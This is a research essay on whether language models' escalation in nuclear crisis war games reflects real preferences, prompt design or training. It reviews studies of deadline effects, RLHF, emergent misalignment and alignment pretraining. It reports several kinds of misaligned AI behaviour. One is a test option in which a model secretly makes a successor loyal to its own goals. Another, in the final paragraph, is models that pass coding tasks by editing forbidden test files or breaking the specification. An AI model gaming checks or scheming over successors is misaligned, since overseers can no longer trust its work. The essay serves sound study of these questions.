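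All five answers matched on 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and at least four matched on 67 percent. A model that picked its favourite option 85 percent of the time on every prompt would give five matching answers about as often, on 44 percent of prompts, but would give at least four on 84 percent. The models therefore seem to have had firm answers to some prompts and to have hardly favoured any option on others. A researcher who tests a single scenario could easily choose either kind.

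*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* looked at language, using its game about an adviser to the only side with nuclear weapons. The prompt supplies nine rounds of history, and the model picks one action from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch) in the tenth and last round. Nine models played three versions of the game in four languages, 30 times each. These are the launch rates for five of them, with English first and Japanese second:

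| Model | Losing badly | Evenly matched | Winning comfortably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

The other four models launched in most runs in every language. Switching from English did not always lower the launch rate. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was winning comfortably, French and Portuguese prompts raised its rate from 53 percent to 100 percent.

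Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, and translation can change a prompt's tone. But a change in tone can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched much less often when it reasoned in Japanese about the English prompt. In the same follow-up experiment, its launch rate with a Japanese prompt was 80 percent when it reasoned in English and 7 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt.

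The follow-up also produced an unexpected result. Without an instruction about reasoning, Sonnet had launched in 40 percent of English runs of the same scenario. Telling it to do all its analysis in English, which it was presumably doing already, raised the rate to 93 percent. The instruction didn't change the game or the stakes. The study's explanation is that forcing deliberate analysis made the model more inclined to optimise. Whatever the reason, such a large effect from an apparently neutral instruction is the best evidence so far for the set-up view.

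### Isolating the prompt's share

An ablation removes or changes one part of a set-up to see whether the behaviour depends on it. Payne varied the scenario but never rewrote just the profiles, just the menu or just the scoring. In other studies, researchers have used such checks to trace some apparent self-preservation in models to ambiguous instructions.

Not every change that affects behaviour counts against a preference. A player with a fixed ranking of outcomes should respond when someone changes what is at stake, and should not respond when someone merely describes the same decision differently. Five ablations would help with the crisis games:

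| Change | Does it alter the stakes? | What the set-up view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the leader profiles, or make both bland | No, but it alters the character | Talk of unpredictability follows the profile |
| Remove the stated objective | Yes | Escalation falls sharply |
| Rename the actions, or let players write their own | No | Nuclear use depends on the names or the list |
| Reward both players for holding back | Yes | Models begin to make concessions |
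| Translate the prompt | No | Choices differ between languages |

Changes to the set-up that don't alter the stakes reveal more about whether models have preferences. Models that began to concede once the rules rewarded concessions would show that they had understood the rules, but a player with preferences would do the same. If they stopped using nuclear weapons because someone had renamed the "Limited Nuclear Use" option, it would be hard to say that they had ranked the outcomes at all.

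A bland profile is hard to write. Leaving the profile out can also shape the character, because a model that knows nothing about its leader may fill the gap with a stock president from its training data or answer as the Assistant. It would be safer to write several different profiles and see how much the play varies between them.

League and Dawson propose testing two of these changes together, using one fixed version of a model and one scenario. They would compare menus with free-form moves, and given goals with self-chosen ones, in a few hundred runs. With 300 runs, 75 for each combination, the experiment would measure the average effects of the menu and the goal to within about 11 percentage points each. It would be much less precise, at about 23 points, on whether a menu matters more when the goal is given, but could still detect effects as large as the one from Japanese reasoning.

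A university department could afford to repeat the games with new profiles. An anonymous blog post, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, estimates from published prices that Payne's whole tournament cost less than $30 to run. The estimate is rough, but the games would be affordable even at ten times that price.

These experiments are unlikely to produce a single figure for how much of the behaviour the prompt explains, because its effect varies by model. When the model's side was winning comfortably, switching from English to Japanese eliminated all of Claude Sonnet's launches but almost none of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 was much more consistent, but the rules also rewarded launching, so it may only have been following the incentive in every language.

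Consistency is more informative when it goes against the incentive. When the sides were evenly matched, Claude Opus 4.6 held back in English, Japanese and French, though thirty runs in each language can't exclude a true launch rate of up to about 10 percent. In Portuguese it launched in 30 percent of runs. But when its side was winning comfortably, it held back in all 120 runs across the four languages. The rules favoured a strike and the prompt gave no moral reason against one, so the set-up view does little to explain that restraint.

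## What training explains, and whether a trained preference is less genuine

When neither the rules nor the prompt explains a model's restraint, as with Claude Opus 4.6 in the game it was winning comfortably, training is the obvious explanation to consider. The crisis games have led to two hypotheses about training, one to explain why GPT-5.2 held back and the other to explain why all three models were so ready to escalate.

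### Feedback that rewards restraint, and books that teach threats

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from RLHF. Human raters favour helpful, harmless and honest answers, so a model that earns high scores for diplomatic language may come to treat avoiding escalation as a goal in itself, even in a game where escalating would win. In the alliance scenario, for example, GPT-5.2's stated objective included "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". GPT-5.2 escalated sharply under a deadline, so Payne thinks RLHF created a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition. On this account, GPT-5.2 holds back until defeat looks certain, and even then it limits its targets.

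If Payne is right, a version of GPT-5.2 saved before RLHF should escalate more readily than the finished model. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, but the hypothesis has two difficulties. First, Anthropic and Google presumably train with human feedback too, yet Claude and Gemini averaged more than twice GPT-5.2's level of escalation in games without a deadline, so OpenAI's feedback would have to reward something that the other companies' feedback did not. Second, in the later game about an adviser to a nuclear power, GPT-5.2 launched a strike in every English run, even when its side was winning comfortably. Restraint that fails only when defeat is near doesn't predict those strikes. The hypothesis could still be right if the restraint depends mainly on the risk of retaliation, which was absent from that game, but then the restraint has less to do with avoiding harm.

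Panda and Reddie suggest that the models have traits in common because they learn from whatever strategic writing is available, and much of it concerns coercion. The classic authors, such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, analyse threats, commitment and resolve. Far less has been written on keeping an intense conventional war from turning nuclear, or on ending a nuclear war after limited use. If this hypothesis is right, models from different companies should escalate in similar ways, base models should do so too, and changing the training text should change the behaviour. The hypothesis fits the fact that none of the three models ever made a concession, but by itself it can't explain why GPT-5.2 was so much calmer than the others.

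The two hypotheses are compatible, since pretraining could give every model a tendency to escalate and RLHF could restrain one model more than the rest. Panda and Reddie obscure this by saying Payne hypothesises that RLHF makes models more inclined to escalate, when he argues the opposite.

Outsiders can test only the finished model, and several training histories could have produced the same moves. GPT-5.2's restraint might come from RLHF, from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, or from writing about the horrors of nuclear war, which is also plentiful. To tell these apart, researchers would need versions of the model from before and after each stage, along with records of what OpenAI rewarded. Payne accepts that he can't prove his hypothesis from outside the company. Panda and Reddie would need to know what text each company used and how a model behaves without it.

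Payne writes that Claude's distinction between threatening cities and destroying them appears nowhere in its training data "as an explicit rule", and infers that it came from Claude's own reasoning. But Anthropic's training data are not public, and he gives no sign of having searched them. The difference between threatening force and using it is central to writing on deterrence, so Claude's training text almost certainly contained many examples of it, and a model can learn a distinction from examples without reading it as a rule.

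Elsewhere in the same paper, Payne argues that Claude's limit was learned, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini were both willing to go to all-out war. But GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only by accident, so neither it nor Claude ever chose it, and Gemini chose it once. A limit that two models share could easily have a common source, such as similar books or safety training.

### How researchers trace a behaviour to its source

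Some developers release their base models, training data and checkpoints (versions saved during training), which researchers can use to find out where a behaviour began. The simplest method is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, by examining attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another. Two groups of heads contribute to sycophancy, one early in the network and one late. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same before and after post-training.

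Post-training therefore strengthened part of this mechanism but did not build it. The ten early heads with the largest effects after post-training had an average effect of 0.116, up from 0.051 in the base model. This probably exaggerates the change, because choosing the heads that ended up strongest favours those that happened to grow. The trend across the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests an increase closer to a third.

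Cognitive biases also seem to come mainly from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that the biases of fine-tuned models depended more on the base model than on the set of instructions used for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can change the opinions a model expresses, and the change depends on the data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models at successive checkpoints during post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the issue, opposed it or stayed neutral. When they fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 0.38, with almost all of the change in the first 9 percent of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, another dataset,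 barely changed neutrality and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's side of the WildChat conversations and tended to avoid taking positions. If so, a model can pick up a disposition from another company's model through training data, without either company intending it.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the later stage, preference optimisation (which includes RLHF), usually changes a model's values little. Some of their figures are larger than this suggests, with one method increasing support on climate change by 0.27 and the standard RLHF algorithm increasing it by 0.20. But their explanation for the generally smaller effects is persuasive. In ordinary preference datasets, the better and worse answers express nearly the same values, so training on them does little to change the model's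 values. When they made the two answers differ clearly in values, preference optimisation did change the model's values. Payne's hypothesis therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI's raters often compared a restrained answer with an aggressive one. If they rarely did, supervised fine-tuning would be a more likely source of GPT-5.2's restraint.

A third method is to search the training records for the source of the behaviour. OpenAI did this after use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent following the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff compared answers to the same task with and without words for such creatures, and traced the habit to the reward for the Nerdy personality. Rewarded answers that mentioned goblins then probably became fine-tuning examples, which made later models more likely to use the word. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun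 training and mentioned goblins even more often. Outsiders could measure how often the word appeared, but they couldn't use this method because they had no access to the reward scores.

Counting how often something appears in text is a poor substitute for such records. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". Among the 122 words the models gave, it ranked only 113th by frequency in ordinary text. The pattern was similar in most of the 95 other categories, such as trees and tools. The most popular answer had an average share of 63 percent, compared with the 12 percent expected if models had drawn their answers in proportion to word frequency. In open models with saved checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning produced the largest shift towards these shared answers. So even if most strategic writing is about coercion,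 as Panda and Reddie say, we can't assume that models will favour coercion to the same degree.

The most convincing method is to change the training data and see what happens. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then presented situations with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the current model's own goals. For some versions they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the training text, showing AI systems behaving well or badly in situations like those in the test. They kept one set of questions out of this process, so that no document matched them. The figures show how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

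| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence for the general idea behind Panda and Reddie's hypothesis, because ordinary writing about AI made a model more likely to make the choices a badly behaved AI system would. But the effect was less straightforward after post-training. Under a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with extra documents about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with extra documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues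 suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, although other ways of adding such text did leave a lasting increase in misaligned behaviour. More text about coercion could therefore make a finished model more or less coercive, depending on its later training.

Small imbalances can also grow. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned three base models on answers to survey questions, varying the share that matched the majority view of one group, such as Democrats, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They measured a model's leaning as

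agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that match the first and second group's majority view. If 70 percent of the training answers were Democratic and the model's agreement with Democrats came out above 0.7, training had amplified the imbalance. On questions like those in the training data, this happened with every model and every pair of groups. The leaning also spread, more weakly, to questions that the training data did not cover. Amplification was smaller when the models reasoned before answering, as they had to in the crisis games.

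The experiments that compared stages of training or changed the training data all used open models, which may differ from the commercial ones in the crisis games. *Not X, but When* (2026) found such a difference in an unrelated behaviour, a mannerism in Mandarin prose. Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, people 0.94 times, and ten of twelve open checkpoints less than 0.5 times. The open models were also small, so size may account for some of the gap. Either way, a researcher who studied only those checkpoints would have seen very little of the mannerism.

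### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also produce behaviour that was not in the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code, and the model became malicious in unrelated conversations too. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and Marks and colleagues explain it by a change in the Assistant character.

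*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces the effect outside code, using incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each kind of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

The effect is also sizeable, at least in GPT-4o. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the original experiment and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on a general test by 13.4. Other models reacted differently, and an earlier team had found that insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B. Across open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, those that began better aligned tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60), though they also had more room to deteriorate.

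The result seems to depend on what the model was like beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The choice of data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares several training sets, one of which contains only odd tastes, such as "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". The sets of bad medical, sports and financial advice were very similar to one another and mostly distant from the insecure code, so the term "emergent misalignment" may cover several different effects.

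In the crisis games, then, a model's strategic style may come from training unrelated to strategy. OpenAI could have produced GPT-5.2's restraint by rewarding tactful replies to angry customers, without any rater ever seeing a war game. In that case, a search of the training records for nuclear crises would find nothing relevant. Likewise, training could fully explain Claude's style even if Payne is right that Claude was never given an explicit rule against all-out war.

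Even a complete copy of the data would sometimes be little help. Liu and colleagues used models with a political leaning to generate training text for smaller models. The smaller models acquired the leaning even though the text contained no explicit opinion questions, so a person reading it might well have found nothing to object to.

### When nobody can find the cause

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that many of the models' preferences are emergent, and compare them to the private preferences of individual people. They point out that developers often reward tedious work, and that post-training rewards have little to do with the contemplative questions models prefer. They also see no obvious source in training for the aversion to real estate.

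Failing to find a training cause is weak evidence that none exists unless the search was likely to find one. Suppose an outsider would spot a training cause, if one existed, one time in ten. The outsider would then find nothing 90 percent of the time when there was a cause and 100 percent of the time when there was none, so finding nothing would hardly favour either possibility. Without base models for comparison, Wang and colleagues probably had little chance of finding a cause. The goblins and the popularity of "serendipity" would have looked just as mysterious to an outsider.

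Wang and colleagues suggest that models avoid unwelcome answers because RLHF taught earlier models to flatter, and that later training only hid the habit. Training could also explain the aversion to tedium, if penalties for wrong answers taught models to avoid situations where they might make mistakes.

Models may prefer the "leisure" questions simply because a probable answer comes easily, whatever the subject. The questions came from essays that models wrote freely, so models would readily write the answers. The similarity of the essays across models needn't indicate a shared inner life either. Parikh found that models also agree about trees, with "oak" making up 95 percent of their answers.

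Researchers could test whether familiarity explains the preference for leisure questions by calculating the probability that each open model assigns to its own answer to every question. Familiarity would be the best explanation if answer probability also predicted choices among the ordinary questions from Quora, and if models no longer favoured leisure questions over others with equally probable answers. This would explain where the preference came from, but the preference could still be real, just as many people like the food they grew up with because it is familiar.

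### Whether a preference's history counts against it

How a preference arose is a separate question from whether it now guides choices. Even if GPT-5.2 avoids escalation only because raters rewarded it for doing so, it may still have a genuine preference for avoiding it. If having a cause like this made a preference less genuine, most human preferences would be less genuine too. Evolution explains why people like sugar, and upbringing explains why some prefer rice to bread. A strict Quaker education may explain why someone is a pacifist, but that doesn't mean they don't really prefer peace.

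The way someone acquired a preference can make us doubt that it is genuine. A man who joins a cult and gives it his savings after months of pressure may really want to give the money, yet we doubt that the wish is his own. "Genuine" can mean that a preference exists and explains what someone does, or that it belongs to the person in some deeper way. Training a model for commercial reasons raises doubts about whether its preferences are genuine in the second sense. Only the first sense matters for predicting whether the model will escalate.

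Trained preferences can also be unusually easy to change. Liu and colleagues produced versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers brought them all back to an even split. Few people change their politics so quickly, but a preference that is easy to remove can still explain choices while it lasts. Some preferences were also harder to remove. When Liu and colleagues used DPO, a form of preference optimisation, on the most extreme versions, balanced data barely moved them, and it took a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split.

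A model's training history can also affect how firmly it holds a preference. Liu and colleagues took models that ended up leaning Republican and applied an intervention meant to override that leaning without retraining. In models trained in two rounds, the intervention flipped 2 percent of answers when both rounds had produced a Republican leaning and 10 percent when the first round had left the model neutral. The first group may have leaned further Republican, so this is only weak evidence that training history matters.

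The best reply to the comparison with people is that training on text might produce mere imitation. Evolution affects what we eat by giving us hunger, which adapts our behaviour to new circumstances. A hungry person will look for food in a supermarket, though evolution never prepared anyone for supermarkets. A model trained on the memoirs of cautious statesmen, however, might write cautious sentences just because such sentences usually come next. The training text would then explain the output directly, without the model ranking any outcomes. If Panda and Reddie are right, much of the escalation in the crisis games could be imitation of this kind, with models writing threats after crises because the books they were trained on do the same.

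The reply is good, but it doesn't show that everything learned from text is imitation. People learn many of their preferences from language too, and a child who first repeats a parent's opinions may later act on them. The reply does show why origins are useful evidence. Imitation is enough to explain a behaviour that has close matches in the training text, but a preference that the system itself uses becomes a better explanation when the behaviour carries over to situations unlike anything in that text.

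To test whether a model is imitating cautious language or choosing by outcome, researchers could design a crisis where the cautious-sounding move has the worse outcome. The rules could state that a rival will destroy a city unless the leader threatens retaliation, and that the threat is certain to work. A model that imitates the language of restraint will tend to offer talks, while one that prefers fewer deaths will make the threat. Researchers could then reverse the consequences while keeping the wording of the moves the same. If the model's choice followed the outcome each time, imitation of cautious prose would be a poor explanation.

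Another way is to control what a model reads and test it on something else, as Tice and colleagues did with their unmatched questions. Documents about AI behaving badly left the rate on these questions unchanged at 40 percent, which looks like imitation of particular stories. Documents about AI behaving well reduced it to 6 percent, so the model had learned something more general, though perhaps only to recognise the option that sounds more virtuous. Testing this would require questions in which the virtuous-sounding action leads to the result that the documents warned against.

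## Whether limits and deadline shifts can come from one fixed preference

A player with fixed preferences can still change its behaviour sharply from one turn to the next, so GPT-5.2's aggression under a deadline doesn't by itself show that its preferences were unstable or that its earlier restraint was a pretence. A short calculation shows how one ranking of outcomes can produce both long restraint and a sudden strike.

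### Why a patient player may strike on the last turn

Suppose a player is losing a crisis and values a win at 1 and a loss at 0. Each turn of waiting gives it a 10 percent chance of recovering and winning. Crossing the nuclear threshold gives it a 70 percent chance of winning, but the player dislikes nuclear use enough to subtract 0.4 from the value of any outcome that involves it. Crossing is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 on any turn.

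On the last turn, waiting is worth only 0.10, so the player crosses. With two turns left, waiting gives it a 10 percent chance of recovering now and, if that fails, the option of crossing on the next turn. Waiting is then worth

0.10 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37

which is more than 0.30, so the player waits. With three turns left waiting is worth 0.43, and with ten it is worth 0.73, so the player waits at every longer horizon too. In a ten-turn game, an observer could see nine turns of restraint followed by a nuclear strike, although the player disliked nuclear use exactly as much on the tenth turn as on the first. Payne explains GPT-5.2's behaviour in much the same way: restraint keeps options open while there is always another turn, and stops doing so when defeat is imminent.

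If the penalty for nuclear use is more than 0.6, crossing is worth less than 0.10 even on the last turn, so the player never does it. Two players with penalties of 0.55 and 0.65 have nearly the same preferences, but only the first will strike at a deadline. A limit in one model and a deadline shift in another may therefore reflect a small difference in the strength of the same preference.

A single player can also show both a limit and a deadline shift. Suppose all-out war would raise the chance of winning to 80 percent but carry a penalty of 0.9. Its value would be −0.1, so the player would never choose it. The same player would still make a limited strike on the last turn. GPT-5.2's record, leaving aside accidents, is roughly like this. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but never chose all-out war.

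### Limits, thresholds and habits

A player that holds back may have an absolute limit, which it will not cross whatever the stakes, or a conditional one, which it will cross if it stands to gain enough. Or it may be acting out of habit, responding to a familiar cue without weighing the outcomes.

A threshold the player is reluctant to cross, an absolute limit and a habit can all look the same until someone changes the game. Making nuclear use more rewarding should eventually lead a reluctant player to cross the threshold, but not a player with an absolute limit. Renaming the nuclear options while keeping their consequences shouldn't affect either of those players, but it could easily disrupt a habit.

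A game can't measure how strong a player's aversion to nuclear use is once it outweighs the value the player places on winning. The player will hold back even when striking guarantees victory and waiting guarantees defeat, as it would if it had an absolute limit. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to make winning more valuable, for example by having a victory save more lives.

The adviser game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* comes close to a clean test of a fixed preference, because the model makes only the last move and launching always wins. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 usually launched when it was losing badly but never when the sides were level. If a level finish counts as half a win, launching gained about half a win when the sides were level and about a whole win when the model was losing. A fixed aversion to launching that outweighs half a win but not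 a whole one would explain both results. However, with a Japanese prompt the model launched less than half the time even when losing, although translating the prompt did not change what a launch would gain.

Habits are easier to find in weaker models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more game tokens in games that might always continue than in games with a known end. But when the prompt identified the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature except one. Smaller models, and base models of every size, contributed the same amount in both kinds of game. The 32-billion-parameter model seems to have associated open-ended games with generosity, without reasoning about what a final round implies.

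GPT-4o mini behaved similarly in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that when each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations discussed how long the game might last, compared with 3 of 10 from OpenAI's model. One of those three mentioned the 75 percent chance, but the model still cooperated because doing so "could foster trust". That looks like a habit, though a strong enough preference for mutual cooperation would produce the same moves.

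### Claude's ceiling and GPT-5.2's restraint

Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out nuclear war, even in the four games it lost, but at least two of those losses did not test whether this was an absolute limit. A limit is tested only when the player knows that crossing it would help. In these two games, Claude was ahead until the decisive turn and had no reason to start an all-out war. It had 3.98 of the 5 points it needed on turn 11 of the 12-turn standoff, and it held more territory going into the last turn of the race for minerals. Both sides moved at once, so Claude saw GPT-5.2's escalation too late to answer it.

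When Claude did know that it was losing, it could sometimes win by threatening cities. It won one game this way from a catastrophic position on turn 40. In its game against itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5 and won on turn 7 with the same threat. None of the games that Payne describes in detail shows Claude facing certain defeat unless it launched all-out war. Its record therefore fits either an absolute limit on all-out war or a strong aversion to it that was never outweighed.

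If the limit was absolute, it seems to have ruled out ordering an all-out war but not risking one. An accident could turn a threat against cities into all-out war. If accidents were equally likely to escalate the conflict by one, two or three rungs, each threat had a 3 to 10 percent chance of starting the war that Claude would not choose. A player whose only aim was to prevent that war would have been wary of making the threat. But the models may not have known the odds, and many people also have moral rules that limit what they do themselves without forbidding every risk they create.

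GPT-5.2's restraint lower on the ladder is a better candidate for a threshold that the model is reluctant to cross but will cross if the stakes are high enough. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne reports that in one deadline game it described the risk as "high but rational under existential stakes". A player weighing that reluctance against a benefit might well write this, but a model can also write it without having weighed anything. If RLHF created the threshold, as Payne suspects, the same calculation applies, because it doesn't depend on where the reluctance came from.

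### The strikes that came early

The worked example implies that a player should cross only on the last turn. Some of the escalations fit. GPT-5.2 struck on turn 15 of 15 in the race for minerals. It threatened Claude's cities one turn before the end of the standoff, and its strikes in the regime survival game also came one turn before the end.

Other escalations came much too early for an approaching deadline to explain them. In the first-strike scenario, which had a limit of 15 turns, Gemini chose all-out war on turn 4. In another game of the same scenario, GPT-5.2 issued a final warning on turn 5, and an accident turned it into all-out war. At least ten turns remained in both games, though Payne links both cases to the deadline. Half of the twelve games with a deadline ended more than two turns before it.

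A fixed preference can also produce early strikes if waiting is dangerous. Let d be the chance that a player who waits loses the game outright before its next turn. With two turns left, waiting is now worth

0.10 + (0.9 − d) × 0.30

and this is less than 0.30 when d is above about 23 percent. If the danger stays that high, the player should cross at once, however many turns remain.

The first-strike scenario told each leader that the opponent might launch within hours and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A model that believed this would estimate d at well above 23 percent. That estimate would explain the early strikes without the deadline, because the same player would strike on turn 4 even if the game had no end. In the standoff, GPT-5.2 was 3.98 points behind and would have lost at 5, so there too it may have been responding to the danger of an immediate knockout.

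A single fixed preference is harder to reconcile with the games without a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost four of them to other models, all by knockout. It led one until turn 40, but its opponents knocked it out earlier in the other three, and it used a tactical nuclear weapon in at most one of those three. The player in the example would have crossed its limit as a knockout became likely. GPT-5.2 remained relatively mild, and when it escalated from a losing position its actions averaged 318, compared with 411 to 415 for the other two models.

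GPT-5.2's beliefs may account for the difference. It regularly expected opponents to do less than they did, so it may not have foreseen the knockouts, whereas it could easily see a final turn stated in the prompt. The deadline might then have changed its forecast of defeat without changing its dislike of nuclear use. The forecasts in Payne's study cover the opponent's next move and the risk of miscalculation, but not the chance of winning, so they can't show whether this happened. Without some independent measure of what a model believed, we could explain almost any strike by choosing a value of d to fit it.

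### Deadlines that came with their own scenarios

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* presents "the deadline effect" as one of the study's most policy-relevant findings and describes GPT-5.2 escalating when explicit deadlines "were introduced". In the counted games, the models never played the same scenario both with and without a deadline, so these games don't provide the controlled comparison that "were introduced" suggests.

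The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. GPT-5.2 won none of its 4 games without a deadline and 6 of its 8 games with one. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, by chance alone is about 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test assumes that the games are independent, but the same three models played each other repeatedly.

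GPT-5.2's use of tactical nuclear weapons gives a clearer result. It used them in one of six games without a deadline (counting both sides of its game against itself) and in all eight with one. A difference this large would arise by chance about 0.3 percent of the time, or about 2 percent without the game against itself.

Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats each game as a separate trial of the deadline. Payne assigned deadlines to whole scenarios, and there were only seven scenarios. GPT-5.2's average peak was higher in all four scenarios with a deadline than in any of the three without. There are 35 ways to pick four scenarios out of seven, so a separation this complete, in either direction, would happen by chance 2 times in 35, or about 6 percent of the time. With four scenarios against three, this comparison cannot give a lower probability, however many games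 are played in each scenario.

It also would not show which feature of the four scenarios mattered. The deadline changed how the game was decided as well as how long it lasted. Being slightly behind on turn 15 meant total defeat in the race for minerals, but in a 40-turn game it left plenty of time to recover. A player with fixed preferences should respond to that difference. But GPT-5.2 might also have responded to the scenario's warnings about national survival, or simply to the urgent language.

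### Traits, situations and if-then profiles

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Trait theories describe someone as aggressive or patient in general, while critics reply that behaviour depends heavily on the situation. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed a way to combine the two views, which *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) applies to models. In their theory, a personality consists partly of stable "if...then..." patterns. One child might lash out when other children tease him but stay calm when an adult tells him off, and another might do the reverse. The two children could be equally aggressive on average and still have different, quite predictable personalities.

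Averages hide differences between the models in the same way. Under a deadline, the mean actions of GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini were 200, 198 and 180, so a researcher who saw only those games might conclude that the three were much alike. Comparing games with and without a deadline shows that GPT-5.2 holds back while there is time left and strikes when defeat is about to become final.

An if-then profile only describes behaviour. Anyone can write one after the fact for any pattern of behaviour, including a thermostat's. A preference should also explain why the conditions matter and predict what happens when they change. In the worked example, raising the chance of recovery from 10 to 35 percent makes waiting worth 0.35 on the last turn, so the player should hold back even at the deadline, whereas a model that strikes whenever it sees a deadline would still strike.

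Situations can also change behaviour by changing beliefs. In Mischel's marshmallow task, a child can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, cite a 2013 study which found that children waited longer partly because they trusted the experimenter to keep the promise. A child who eats the marshmallow at once may be impatient, or may just doubt that the larger reward will come.

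Some models' profiles are clearer in experiments with a known final round than in the crises. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models and told them how many rounds each game would last. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round 9, then not at all in round 10.

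A constant preference for points could produce a deadline shift. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat opponent earns 30 points over ten rounds. One who cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32 (27 + 5), because the opponent has no chance to retaliate. Affonso puts Gemini 3 Flash in the same group, although a deadline barely changed its average action in the nuclear crises. Deadline shifts therefore seem to depend on the game as well as the model.

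Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have reasoned about the ending. It may just have kept responding to its opponent's previous move, as in earlier rounds. Across all rounds, it cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after an opponent defected. At those rates, it would have cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10 if about 59 percent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. The leading models in Affonso's study played each fixed opponent only once per game, so the individual percentages are rough.

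### What pressure does to models

A deadline adds pressure as well as changing the incentives, and several experiments suggest that pressure wording alone can affect models' choices. Ozer and Nti gave seven models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, then calculated a discount rate from the answers. The rate is higher when someone gives up more future money to be paid now. A sentence about being under pressure raised the rate 2.8-fold when it came at the start of a fresh conversation, and 12.6-fold when it followed questions the model had already answered.

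The sums and the delays were on the same scale both times, so a fixed preference between them doesn't explain the gap. Ozer and Nti think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer. Another version, which described repeated failure and frustration without mentioning pressure, had no clear effect once they excluded questionnaires in which a model gave the same letter for every answer. Repetition could have a similar effect in the crisis games, where a model faced the same decision every turn as the deadline approached.

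In their second study, Ozer and Nti had models write small programs that had to pass five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. A model could pass all five only by editing the test file, which the prompt forbade, or by writing code that broke the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did either in 240 attempts, with or without pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol did one or the other in 86 percent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent.

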